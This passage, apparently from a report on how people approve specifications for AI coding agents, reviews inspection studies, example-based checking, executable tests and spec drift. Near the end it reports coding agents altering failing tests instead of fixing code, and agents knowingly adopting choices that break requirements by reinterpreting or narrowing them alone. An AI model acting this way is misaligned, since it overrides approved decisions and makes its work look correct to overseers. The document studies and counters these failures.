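| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenarios helped both groups, but most teams still missed about half the faults or more. The best team in either experiment found 74%. The true percentages may be lower, because the researchers could count only the faults they knew about. Each figure for the professionals is an average of only two teams, so the gap between them and the students may be due to chance.

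Students did no better with the checklists, and professionals did worse. This is a reason for some caution about Spec Kit's checklist command, although a checklist written for one feature may work better than general questions.

Meetings didn't help either. The professionals found 5.0% of the faults for the first time at the meeting, but failed to record 6.7% that a reader had already found. A team that only wants to find faults could merge its readers' lists without meeting, though it might still want to meet to agree on what to build.

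In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) gave software developers at a NASA laboratory roles to adopt as they read requirements, instead of classes of fault to look for. A reader in the tester's role drafts tests, one in the designer's role a design, and one in the user's role a manual. For each requirement, the tester considers whether there is enough information to write a test, whether another requirement would demand a contradictory result, and whether a programmer could interpret the sentence differently.

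One of the documents described a cash machine. Suppose it had contained the rule "The machine keeps the card after three wrong PINs." To write a test for this rule, the reader must decide whether the three attempts have to happen during one visit. Someone who only reads the rule can easily miss that question.

In the main run, in 1995, developers found an average of 24.6% of the planted faults in ordinary documents with their usual method and 32.1% when reading in a role. Basili and colleagues also combined individual results into hypothetical teams of three, which found 48.2% of the faults with the usual method and 62.4% with roles. Everyone used their usual method first, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a smaller pilot the year before, individuals had shown no significant improvement.

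The document seems to have mattered more than the reading method. On specifications from NASA's own field, simulated teams using the usual method found 30% of the faults in the pilot and 79% in the main run. Between the two runs, the researchers shortened the documents, corrected their general descriptions, added practice sessions and moved the readers from their desks to a classroom. The improvement was much larger than any reading technique produced, but the participants were different too, so nobody can tell which change helped.

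Later replications gave mixed results. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reviewed nine earlier studies. Of the eight that compared scenarios or roles with ordinary reading or checklists, five favoured scenarios or roles, two found no significant difference and one was inconclusive. One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that cruise control was more common in American cars, so the American readers knew better what the specification should have contained. Nobody could test this with the available data, but it fits the earlier point that validation depends on knowing the domain.

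Regnell and colleagues then compared the roles in a study with 30 students. Students reading as testers, designers and users did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, or in which ones. The benefit in other studies may therefore come from having to produce something while reading, not from dividing up the roles. If so, an approver who works alone could get much of that benefit by drafting a few tests before accepting a spec.

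### Faults that everyone misses

Adding more readers helps less than one might expect. In the experiment by Regnell and colleagues, 15 students read each document, and the average student found about 24% of the faults. If every fault were equally easy to spot and the students read independently, the chance that all 15 would miss a particular fault would be

(1 − 0.24)^15 ≈ 0.016

All 15 students missed the same five of the 29 faults in one document and the same six of the 30 in the other, though 12 of them found the easiest fault in the second document. If every fault were equally hard to find, they would all miss only about half a fault on average in a document with 30. Because some faults are obvious and others are nearly invisible, additional readers tend to find the same ones again.

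Many of the invisible faults are probably omissions, which are harder to spot than wrong statements because the reader has to think of what is missing. The overall detection rates in the inspection experiments don't show how much harder, because they combine omissions with other faults. In Farrag's test, which offers the clearest comparison, agents that read only the document missed a larger share of the omitted decisions than of the errors visible in the text.

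The tester's procedure is good at finding details missing from a requirement. It is less likely to reveal that a whole requirement is missing, because the tester starts from the requirements on the page. Someone drafting a user manual has to describe a customer's whole transaction, and may notice that the cash machine has no way to cancel a withdrawal. Basili and colleagues suggest that if the user's role proves best at exposing omissions, a project prone to them could assign more readers to that role. Regnell and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a large difference between roles.

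A more basic limitation is that all these experiments had an answer key. Before their main run, Basili and colleagues decided that each document's general description had to be absolutely correct, so that readers had some basis for judging the detailed requirements. Someone approving a real specification has no section that is guaranteed to be correct. The detection rates measure how well people notice where a document departs from what was already decided, and don't show whether a bank's customers would have wanted that cash machine.

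### Judging one example at a time

A person who can't judge a general rule may still be able to judge a particular case. TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, turns this into a procedure. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe these steps:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
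3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and chooses a test on which the programs disagree.
4. The user answers whether the result in the test is right. They can also answer that the function has no defined result for that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and asks about another test, up to a set limit.

The user ends up with the remaining programs and a list of approved tests. To choose a test t, TiCoder counts the programs that pass it (p) and those that fail it (f), and calculates

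s(t) = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

If all the programs agree, the score is 0 and the question can't separate them. If they split evenly, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them.

Lahiri gives the example of a user who types "Find the shared elements from two lists." Suppose the model writes four programs. (The programs are invented, but the two tests are Lahiri's.)

| Program | What it returns | For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
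|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each shared value once, in the order of the first list | [2,3] | [2] |
| B | Each shared value as often as both lists contain it | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| C | Every item of the first list that also occurs in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| D | Each shared value once, in the order of the second list | [2,3] | [2] |

In one test, the proposed result for the first pair of lists is [2,3]. All four programs pass, so the test scores 0. In the other, the proposed result for the second pair is [2,2]. B and C pass but A and D fail, so this test scores 2/2 = 1. TiCoder presents the test with the higher score for approval. Lahiri's user rejects it because they want each shared value only once, so TiCoder discards B and C.

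A and D remain and differ only in the order of their results. A test with the lists [1,3] and [3,1] would distinguish them. The user may never have thought about duplicates or order, but the questions raise both without requiring them to read code.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 people, who each did three small programming tasks with a different assistant for each. The assistant offered four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from a standard collection of programming tasks, and the participant had to identify the correct one. With no questions beforehand, participants answered correctly 40% of the time on average. When they first answered two yes-or-no questions about tests, they were correct 84% of the time, reported less mental effort, and took no longer overall. When they had to supply the tests' expected results themselves, they were correct 64% of the time,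 which was not significantly better than the 40% without questions.

The increase from 40% to 84% is large, but the study's conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that would each catch one or two of the wrong programs. Participants who answered correctly then had only three or four programs left to compare, so even a guess was more likely to be right. The tasks were short, self-contained functions. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but according to the study's list, nine of the 15 came from academia.

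The participants also worked from a description the researchers gave them, not from their own intentions. The researchers answered their questions about it and marked their choices against a reference program. The results show that examples can help people recognise code that fits a known intention, but they don't show whether examples help people discover what they want, which matters more for approving a spec.

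TiCoder also depends on correct answers. If a user mistakenly accepts a wrong result, TiCoder discards the correct program. In a larger test, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference program that never made this mistake. On one set of tasks, GPT-4-turbo's first choice was correct 69.8% of the time without questions, 80.7% after one yes-or-no question and 83.1% after five, so most of the improvement came from the first question. Current models would probably write more of these functions correctly at the first attempt, but users still have to specify whether they want duplicates.

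One test in that experiment checked what a function should return for an empty list. Of 80 distinct programs, eight passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference program crashed too, so the simulated user answered "undefined" and TiCoder discarded nothing. For a person approving a spec, this could have been the most useful question in the session, because the description left out what should happen in that case.

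For a whole feature, the questions would have to describe events. For example, if a customer takes their card but leaves the cash in the slot for a minute, should the machine pull the cash back in? Most people at a bank could answer this. Finding such questions automatically is harder, because TiCoder needs a range of plausible programs to compare, and Lahiri notes that generating them becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

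### Prototypes and walk-throughs

A throwaway prototype lets people judge software without answering questions about it. The team builds a rough version to learn from and then discards it. For the cash machine, a few screens connected to pretend accounts would be enough. Within a minute, a customer might be annoyed at having to choose a receipt before seeing their balance. Someone reading the specification could approve the same order of screens without realizing it would be annoying.

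A simulated walk-through needs no code. Someone imagines a person in a particular situation, then follows the specification step by step, describing what the software would do. Suppose a customer withdraws €100 from a cash machine, and the power fails after the bank has reduced their balance but before the notes come out. If nobody can find the next step in the specification, it has an omission.

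A coding agent can play the machine in this exercise. It needs instructions to answer only from the text and to reply "not specified" when the text has no answer. Otherwise it may invent a sensible answer, such as returning the money overnight, and the approver will think the specification covers the case. Somebody still has to choose the situations, and the exercise won't cover a power failure if nobody in the group thinks of it.

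The evidence for walk-throughs here is indirect. Basili's readers drafted manuals or tests, so they had to follow the specified behaviour through concrete cases, as people do in a walk-through. But they worked alone, and the gains were moderate.

### Is it better to build first and specify afterwards?

Prototypes used to take so long to build that teams had to limit how many they made. An agent can now produce a rough working version in an afternoon or less, so one can reasonably ask why anyone should approve a written specification first. The approver could try the software, ask for changes until it felt right, and then have the agent write a specification of the result. This would address Royce's complaint about how late people first experience their requirements. It would also suit the people in Agarwal's interviews whose intent developed as they built.

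One objection to prototypes is that people who have seen one version tend to suggest changes to it and may not consider a different approach. The TiCoder study offers a little evidence about this. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

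This evidence is suggestive at best. On another task, everyone who saw a wrong answer rejected it, so participants didn't simply approve whatever they saw. Each group was also tiny, and a test result is much easier to reject than an application someone has spent an hour getting used to.

The other objection is that a prototype hides failure cases. A demonstration normally follows the path where everything works. The cash machine's screens look equally finished whether or not the software can recover from a power failure, so a viewer has no reason to ask about it. If the agent then writes the specification from the code, it will record whatever the code does. Comparing the specification with the code won't reveal a problem, just as it wouldn't with requirements derived from a design. The approver may also mistake the agent's guess about power failures for a decision by the team.

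Building first therefore makes the most sense for behaviour that people can see and try, such as the order of the screens. It works poorly for security, recovery from errors and anything else that rarely comes up in a demonstration. For those, the approver needs tests or walk-throughs that start from the failure.

Because agents can write code quickly, a team can also reduce the anchoring that a prototype causes by asking for two that differ on an open question. For example, one could return the card before the cash and the other afterwards. The viewer then has to choose between them, much as a TiCoder user chooses between the two readings of "shared elements". This doesn't help with questions that nobody has raised. If nobody has asked what should happen in a power failure, both prototypes may handle it in the same way.

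Once the team knows what it wants, it can write the specification and have the agent build the real version. With an agent doing the work, the team has less reason to keep the prototype's code just because somebody paid for it. But the new version may lose details that people liked in the prototype, such as showing the balance before asking about a receipt. The approver has to make sure the specification includes these details, and may not notice a missing one until they try the finished machine.

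## Do executable specifications make approval more reliable?

An executable specification is one a computer can check against the software. If a test checks that the cash machine shows the balance screen before the receipt question, a rebuilt version without that screen fails, and the approver doesn't have to spot the omission. Writing a test also forces somebody to choose exact values. But the approver often reads a sentence while the computer runs code, and the two may not match.

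### Three ways to check the expiry rule

Behaviour-driven development (BDD) describes software through examples that double as tests. ACCU's *Effective Behavior Driven Development* traces it to the mid-2000s, when it grew out of test-driven development, the practice of writing a test before the code. Developers, testers and business staff first talk through examples, then write them in a fixed format and finally automate them, as *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The format uses "Given" for the situation, "When" for the event and "Then" for the result. For the password-reset email, a scenario might be:

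```
Given the server accepted Ana's reset request at 10:00
When Ana opens the link from that request at 10:31
Then the page tells Ana that the link has expired
And Ana can still log in with the old password
```

To make this run, a programmer writes code for each sentence, and a tool such as Cucumber connects the two, according to *PICKLES* (2026). For the second sentence, this "glue code" might set a test clock to 10:31 and open the link. An approver normally sees only the sentences. If the glue code for the last sentence uses a browser where Ana is already logged in, the test passes regardless of what happened to the password.

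The exact times can also make people too confident in the specification. Email in a test environment usually arrives at once, so a program that wrongly counts the 30 minutes from delivery also passes. To catch that mistake, the specification needs another line in which the email arrives at 10:20.

A contract attaches conditions to one part of a program, usually a single function. Bertrand Meyer developed the idea in the 1980s under the name "design by contract". If the precondition holds when the function starts, the postcondition must hold when it finishes. The function that changes Ana's password might have this contract:

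- Precondition: the link exists, nobody has used it, and the server accepted its request less than 30 minutes ago.
- Postcondition: the account that the link belongs to has the new password, and every other account has the same password as before.

The time limit is in the precondition, so the contract doesn't cover what the function does with an older link. Some other part of the program has to check the link's age first. A reader could easily mistake the contract for a promise to reject old links.

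Software can check a contract every time it runs, so it may catch errors in real use that no tester thought of. Lahiri notes that these checks slow the program down and find an error only when it occurs. Checking that each password reset left all other accounts' passwords unchanged would be far too slow on a large site, so a team would probably do that only during testing.

Property-based tests, which try a general rule on many random inputs, began with QuickCheck, a library for the Haskell programming language. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019) describes their later spread to Python through a library called Hypothesis. For the reset email, the rule might be:

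> No link changes a password 30 minutes or more after the server accepted the request for that link, whatever the order of requests, deliveries and clicks.

Suppose the agent's code stores only the time of each user's latest request. Ana asks for one link at 10:00 and another at 10:20, then opens the first at 10:40. The server checks the time of the second request, which is only 20 minutes old, and accepts the expired link. The scenario above passes because it has only one request. The contract probably misses the bug too, since it would look up the same wrong time. A property-based test that generates random sequences of events has a good chance of producing this sequence.

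The first failing sequence may contain dozens of irrelevant events. The testing tool then removes events that aren't needed to reproduce the failure, until perhaps two requests and one click are left. This step, called shrinking, gives the approver an example short enough to judge.

| | Scenario | Contract | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page for an expired link is blank | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
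| A reset also changes the password of a second account with the same address | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| A second request extends the life of the first link | Misses it | Probably misses it | Probably catches it |
| Who can read it | Anyone who knows the site | Mostly programmers | Anyone can read the rule, but only programmers can read the test |

A team could write more scenarios to catch the other two bugs, but only if somebody thought of them first.

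### Do people read the scenarios?

Scenarios are attractive for approval mainly because people outside the development team can read them. Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou, in *Maintaining Behaviour Driven Development Specifications*, report a 2017 survey of 75 BDD practitioners, 67% of whom said that end users can easily understand specifications in this form. However, none of the 44 respondents who gave their job was an end user, so the figure mostly shows what developers believe about end users. One respondent, who had used BDD for a couple of years, found that people outside testing were "also not interested in test cases", however readable they were.

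Scenarios also need maintenance. In the same survey, 61% said that duplication can make a specification hard to extend or change. *Given, When, Then, Again* (Mughal, Fatima and Bilal, 2026) examined 347 public repositories with 1.1 million steps (the individual Given, When and Then sentences) and found that 80.2% of steps are exact copies of a step elsewhere. This copying has a benefit, because reusing a sentence lets a programmer reuse its glue code. The paper's more informative estimate is that 75% of scenarios contain repeated steps that the team could move to a shared introduction at the top of the file. That estimate comes from a classifier trained on 200 examples, and the people who labelled them agreed only moderately about which repetitions were worth removing.

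Repeated steps lengthen the review and make it harder to see what is new in each scenario. They also make changes riskier. If the team shortens the time limit on links from 30 minutes to 15, any scenario in which someone opens a link after 20 minutes will fail, even if it is about something else. For each failure, someone then has to decide whether the scenario or the software is wrong.

Language models can write scenarios that people rate highly. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, had Claude and Llama turn Canadian food-safety rules into 60 Gherkin specifications. Ten students gave them one of the top two ratings for clarity in every assessment and for completeness in 94.2%, although their comments noted some omissions and invented content.

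One specification that Hassani and colleagues present as a good example shows what a reader can miss. The law limits bacteria in liquid, dried and frozen whole egg. Claude's scenario applies the limit to any "egg product", which could include egg white. A person can infer the restriction from the introduction, which cites the relevant section of the law. But that introduction is only a comment to the testing tool, and the steps the tool would run don't contain the restriction. (Hassani and colleagues didn't automate the scenarios, so nobody had to deal with this.)

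### How Kiro turns requirements into properties

According to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, which Amazon updated in August 2026, the process begins while Kiro writes the design:

1. Kiro looks for EARS criteria that it can test as general rules and rewrites them as properties.
2. It links each property to the original criterion and to a task.
3. It writes the test, including a generator that produces the random inputs.
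4. If the user runs the test and it fails, Kiro either repairs the code or asks whether to change the code, the test or the requirement.

The tests are optional by default. If the user changes the requirement in the last step, the approved text changes too, so the approver should see it again.

Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses a traffic-light simulator as an example. One criterion is that no two directions may be green at once. Kiro turns this into the property that, for any sequence of operations, at most one direction has a green light. The translation is faithful, but the property would make a poor specification for a real junction. Lights that stay red forever would satisfy it, while an ordinary junction, where northbound and southbound traffic get a green light together, would violate it. Both problems are in the rule, not the test code, and testing with more random inputs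 wouldn't reveal that the rule is wrong.

Translation can introduce other mistakes. Amazon warns that software can misbehave and still pass if the property is too weak, and that rules involving outside services may need a different kind of test. The test will also miss the bug with Ana's two links if the generator creates only one request per user, even though the property still begins with "whatever the order of requests". An approver who can't read the generator could ask to see twenty of the sequences it produced and check whether any contains a second request from the same user.

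Rare failures take luck as well. If a share p of the generated inputs triggers a bug, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In Kiro's example, the testing library Hypothesis generates 100 inputs. If each input had a 1% chance of triggering a bug, the bug would go undetected with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, the software had to save a chat application's access keys and return them unchanged. The 75th input exposed a bug, so the test would have missed it if it had stopped after 50 inputs.

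### Accepting the right behaviour and rejecting the wrong behaviour

The two faults in the traffic-light rule have names. A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all wrong behaviour. Let G be the set of programs that people would be happy with, and Sat(S), as before, the set of programs that satisfy the specification S. Then

S is sound if G ⊆ Sat(S)

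S is complete if Sat(S) ⊆ G

The traffic-light rule is unsound because it excludes the ordinary junction, and incomplete because it allows permanent red.

Nobody can list every program in G, so Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, estimates both qualities from tests. Each test has an input and a correct output. To measure soundness, Lahiri checks that the specification accepts the correct output. To measure completeness, he alters the output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an item from a list or adding a random number to an integer, and calculates

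completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

One specification he tested was for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 had written it, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". It has two rules: every element of the result must occur in both lists, and the result must not contain duplicates. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct result is [4,5].

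| Result | Does the specification accept it? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | Yes | Yes |
| [6] | No, because 6 is only in the first list | No |
| [4] | Yes | No |
| [5] | Yes | No |
| [] | Yes | No |

The empty list passes because it contains no element that could break either rule. Lahiri's altered outputs included [4] and [5], and the specification scored 0.6, the score it would get for rejecting three of five wrong outputs. A corrected specification would require that an element be in the result if, and only if, it is in both lists. It would reject [4] because 5 is in both lists but missing from the result.

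Lahiri found at least two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that no difference exceed the result. A program that always returned a million would satisfy it for most everyday lists. But the scores agreed with the human labels for most of the 64 specifications he checked.

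The tests can be wrong too. In the same collection, one test gave the cube of 5 as 25, so a correct specification failed the soundness check. Both scores also depend on which outputs the tool tries. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound by this measure. Adding an item to [4,5] would not have exposed the missing half of the rule. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a wider search that tries random outputs first, then small changes to the correct one.

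This measurement doesn't require a finished program, so an approver could have it before the agent starts building. An approver can also do a rough version by hand, imagining a program that does as little as possible while still satisfying the text. For the expiry property, that program is a website where no reset link works, so the specification needs a second rule that an unused link changes the password if the user opens it before it expires.

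### How complete are the specifications that models write?

Early results were encouraging. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tested models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. The models' postconditions caught 64 bugs, about one in eight of those considered. In one case, a function that reverses a line's direction kept only about ten digits of precision, which caused errors far from the starting point. GPT-4's postcondition required the new direction to be the exact opposite of the old one, and the faulty function violated it.

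*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) is a newer, harder test that uses 420 functions from 121 open-source projects, with an average of about 24 faulty versions of each. A set of postconditions counts as complete only if it accepts the original function and rejects every faulty version. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested, but it wrote complete sets for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java ones.

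The newer standard is all or nothing, so these figures don't mean that models got worse after 2023. If a set of postconditions had a 95% chance of rejecting each of 24 faulty versions, independently, it would reject them all only 29% of the time. The five models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better. The more useful result for an approver is that, for most of the models, fewer than half of the sets that accepted the original function were complete. So when an agent reports that its contract passes every test on working code, the approver learns little about whether the contract would catch a bug.

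### Benchmark tests as flawed specifications

In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for coding agents, people approved specifications in the form of tests. An agent receives a description of a problem from a real project and changes the code. Tests that the agent can't see then determine whether the change is correct, so those tests are the actual specification. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each candidate problem to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions, and kept 500.

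OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests loaded a function named get_annotation, so any solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't cover. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two other bugs that the original developers had fixed at the same time.

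The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 struggled with. But it amounts to 82 problems, about one in six of the benchmark's 500, and three reviewers had approved each one. Reading a test next to the problem description evidently isn't enough to notice every correct solution the test would reject. Many of the flaws became visible only after a model had attempted the problem many times.

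Tests for the reset email could easily have either kind of flaw. A test might fail unless the code contains a function called revokeAllSessions, or it might require a reset to end other sessions when the approved text doesn't say whether it should. In the second case, the agent may still build something sensible, but whoever wrote the test has made that decision instead of the approver.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while agents doing a parallel review named it in 4.1%. VentureBeat reports that the company Datacurve also found that the tests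 rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. However, Datacurve sells a rival benchmark and used a language model as the judge.

Even sound and complete tests wouldn't cover everything a project's maintainers care about. METR (2026) had four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes, and concluded that maintainers would not merge many of the changes that pass the tests.

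### Should specifications be executable at all?

Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued in 1989 that specifications generally shouldn't be executable. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarises their objections and replies to them. Both sides used "executable" to mean that a computer could run the specification itself and get an answer before anyone had written the real program, which is a stronger kind of execution than running a test.

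Hayes and Jones objected that an executable language can't express everything people want to require. They also thought that running individual cases was much weaker than proving a general statement. A specification that computes one answer may exclude equally good ones, or lead programmers to copy its method.

Fuchs considered incorrect software a more serious problem than limited languages, and wanted users to see the behaviour before programmers had made all the design decisions. He also showed that several of Hayes and Jones's own examples could run almost unchanged. Their sorting specification requires only that the result contain the same numbers as the input, in order. A computer can run this by trying one arrangement after another until it finds one in order. Ten numbers have 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements, so this method is too slow for practical sorting, but it is enough to show someone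 what the specification means.

For an approver, Fuchs has the stronger argument about seeing behaviour early. The objection that executable specifications can exclude good answers still holds, and the test that required a function named get_annotation is a modern example. Contracts largely avoid this problem because they check an answer without computing it. For example, a contract that requires "the same numbers, in order" allows any method of sorting.

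The objection about proof is weaker now that software can prove that certain programs satisfy their contracts for every possible input. But such a proof doesn't show that the contract captures the intended behavior. GPT-4's specification for finding common elements came with a program that provably satisfied it, and a program that always returned the empty list would have satisfied it too.

Some reasonable requirements still cannot be expressed as tests. For example, no number of test runs can establish that "nobody can guess a reset link", because that depends on how the server generates the links. A team that accepts only executable criteria might replace this requirement with "every link contains 32 characters", which a predictable link could also satisfy. Requirements that tests cannot express should stay in the specification as prose, with a person responsible for judging them.

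### Approving tests that the agent wrote

The agent usually writes the tests as well as the code, so someone still has to compare each test with the requirement. Amazon's engineers call this a chicken-and-egg problem and describe the comparison as tedious and error-prone. There is little direct evidence on how well people do it. The TiCoder study suggests that people can judge single expected results, but the engineers who approved SWE-bench Verified missed many flaws in longer tests.

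Before Kiro writes tests for a bug, it asks the user to review its description of the bug and the suspected cause. The tests must then fail on the unrepaired code for the predicted reason, because a test that passes before the repair isn't testing the bug. For example, if reset links stop working after three minutes, a test that opens a ten-minute-old link must fail before the repair.

This check is much less informative for a new feature, because nearly every test fails when the feature doesn't exist yet. A better check is to break the finished feature on purpose, as Zhang and Zhai did with their faulty versions. The agent could change the limit to 40 minutes, let a link work twice and leave the database copy of the token readable, reporting which tests fail after each change. An approver can read that report without understanding the test code. If no test fails when a link works twice,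 either a test is missing or nobody has decided whether links should work twice. The agent will probably overlook the same faults when breaking the feature as it did when writing the tests, so the approver should add a few faults of their own.

The tests should come from the approved requirements, as in aviation's requirements-based testing, and not from the agent's code. They also need to be protected from later changes by the agent. SMEStreet's *Kiro Rolls Out New IDE Features For Smarter Spec-Based Coding* reports that AI models often change a failing test instead of repairing the code. If the agent can change 10:31 to 10:41 in Ana's scenario without asking anyone, it can undo the approver's decision about the time limit whenever the test fails.

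## Does the agent build what was approved?

Suppose a specification says that a login session expires after 30 minutes, but the finished software keeps people logged in for 60. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to distinguish two problems. If the agent built 60 minutes from a spec that asked for 30, that is implementation drift. If the team later decided on 60 minutes and changed the code but not the spec, that is spec decay. (If the spec had never mentioned an expiry time, the 60 minutes would be one of the decisions it left to the agent.)

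A test of the 30-minute rule fails in the same way for drift and decay, but the team fixes drift by changing the code and decay by changing the spec and its test. Someone who mistakes drift for decay writes the agent's error into the spec as a requirement, while someone who makes the reverse mistake brings back a limit the team had dropped, perhaps because people kept losing half-finished forms.

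If the project's history shows that the 60 minutes appeared in the change that first built the login page, drift is more likely. If they appeared months later, a request may explain them. But an agent working on something else could also have made the later change by mistake, and a decision made in a meeting may not be recorded. Somebody who knows what the team wants has to decide whether the spec or the code is right, because an agent told to "make the spec and the code agree" could edit either one.

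Most of the practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues had seen spec and code diverge, but the interviews don't show how often it happens. ANCHOR, a benchmark that Abdo and Brom cite, gives some indication. It tests whether coding agents follow constraints such as which files to change and which checks to run. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but it met every constraint in only 19.0% of the tasks. These constraints mostly concern how the agent works, so the figures could be quite different for requirements about what the software does.

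### Requirements the agent reads but doesn't meet

Some drift comes from simple misreading. When Böckeler used Spec Kit to extend an existing application in September 2025, the planning step produced notes about classes the project already had. The agent later mistook these notes for a specification and generated duplicates of the classes. Current agents may be less prone to this mistake. But tests of the new feature could pass despite the duplicates, so a team might not notice them until somebody fixed a bug in only one copy of a class.

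In other cases, the agent understands a requirement but doesn't meet it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a choice that meets a requirement, then adopt one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

Let D be the task description, r a requirement in it, and B the premises the agent holds when it decides. Specification satisficing occurs when:

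1. the agent considers a choice that meets r, given D;
2. it commits to another choice it has considered, which does not meet r, given D;
3. it accepts that choice, because the choice does meet r, given B.

The definition builds on Zave and Jackson's argument that whether a machine meets a requirement depends on what one assumes. Here the agent has added an assumption that D doesn't support, and that makes the wrong program appear to meet the requirement.

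Wang and Zhang's main example is a task for cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. The agent had to add a method called refine that uses new data to fix fields that failed to convert, "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose field a converted to 1, b and c failed, and the new data contains 9 for a and 2 for b. After refine runs, a should still be 1 and b should be 2.

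The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. But its version would have lost the original error message for c. The task didn't require keeping that message, but the agent tried to. It merged all the old input with all the new data, which meant the 9 could overwrite the 1. In its reasoning it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests, and the task counted as failed. A later attempt showed that the code could keep both the error message and the old value.

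Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types. The examples below are invented for the 30-minute session.

| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can be read another way. | "Expire" could mean asking for the password again before a payment. |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases won't arise. | Nobody leaves the mobile app open, so only the website needs the limit. |
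| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough. | Checking for old sessions once an hour is close enough. |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement matters more. | Users must not lose unsaved work, so a session with an open form never expires. |

The last example may well be a real conflict that the approver missed. The agent should tell the approver about it instead of resolving it alone.

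Asking an agent to look for its own mistakes doesn't help much, since it doesn't treat these choices as mistakes. Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. It sends a message, falsely attributed to the task's writers, telling the agent that they may revise the text and asking where it has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and why. The agent is now advising on the text, so it has a reason to report such choices. In further messages, SATISFIX tells the agent that the first message didn't come from the task's writers and that the task won't change, then has it check each reported choice against the task.

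On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, this raised the pass rate of GPT-5.6 Luna from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. The best of three ordinary self-correction methods reached 46.24%. The average cost per task rose from $0.64 to $0.90. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved by about four percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B by about six.

Wang and Zhang also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

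| Version, with GPT-5.6 Luna | Pass rate in one run |
|---|---|
| Full method | 49.6% |
| Without the adviser role | 43.4% |
| Without the check of each reported choice | 47.8% |
| Ordinary self-review instead of both | 44.2% |
| No intervention | 43.4% |

The adviser role seems to account for most of the gain, but each figure comes from a single run. The drop from 49.6% to 43.4% is seven tasks, and the drop to 47.8% is two. Pass rates typically varied by about three points between runs of the same version, so the smaller drop could easily be chance.

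Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek in 105. These counts don't measure how often the finished code would have been wrong, because they include choices the agents were still unsure about, and the question itself encourages agents to report them. Reconsidering many choices at once may do harm. On tasks where DeepSeek reconsidered three or more, its pass rate was 44.4% with the method and 54.2% without it.

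In spec-driven development, someone can actually revise the text, so no pretence would be needed. The agent could send its report to the approver before it starts coding. Wang and Zhang didn't test this, but an approver could easily accept or reject a statement like "I plan to check for old sessions once an hour."

### An audit of a workflow with approval gates

Abdo and Brom studied whether an agent stayed within what they had approved. In their workflow for Claude Code, the user approves each document in turn, including the task list. An orchestrator agent then gives each task to a separate executor agent, with a list of files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project's files with an inventory taken at the start of the round. Work should stop if the orchestrator finds a change to a file that no task declared.

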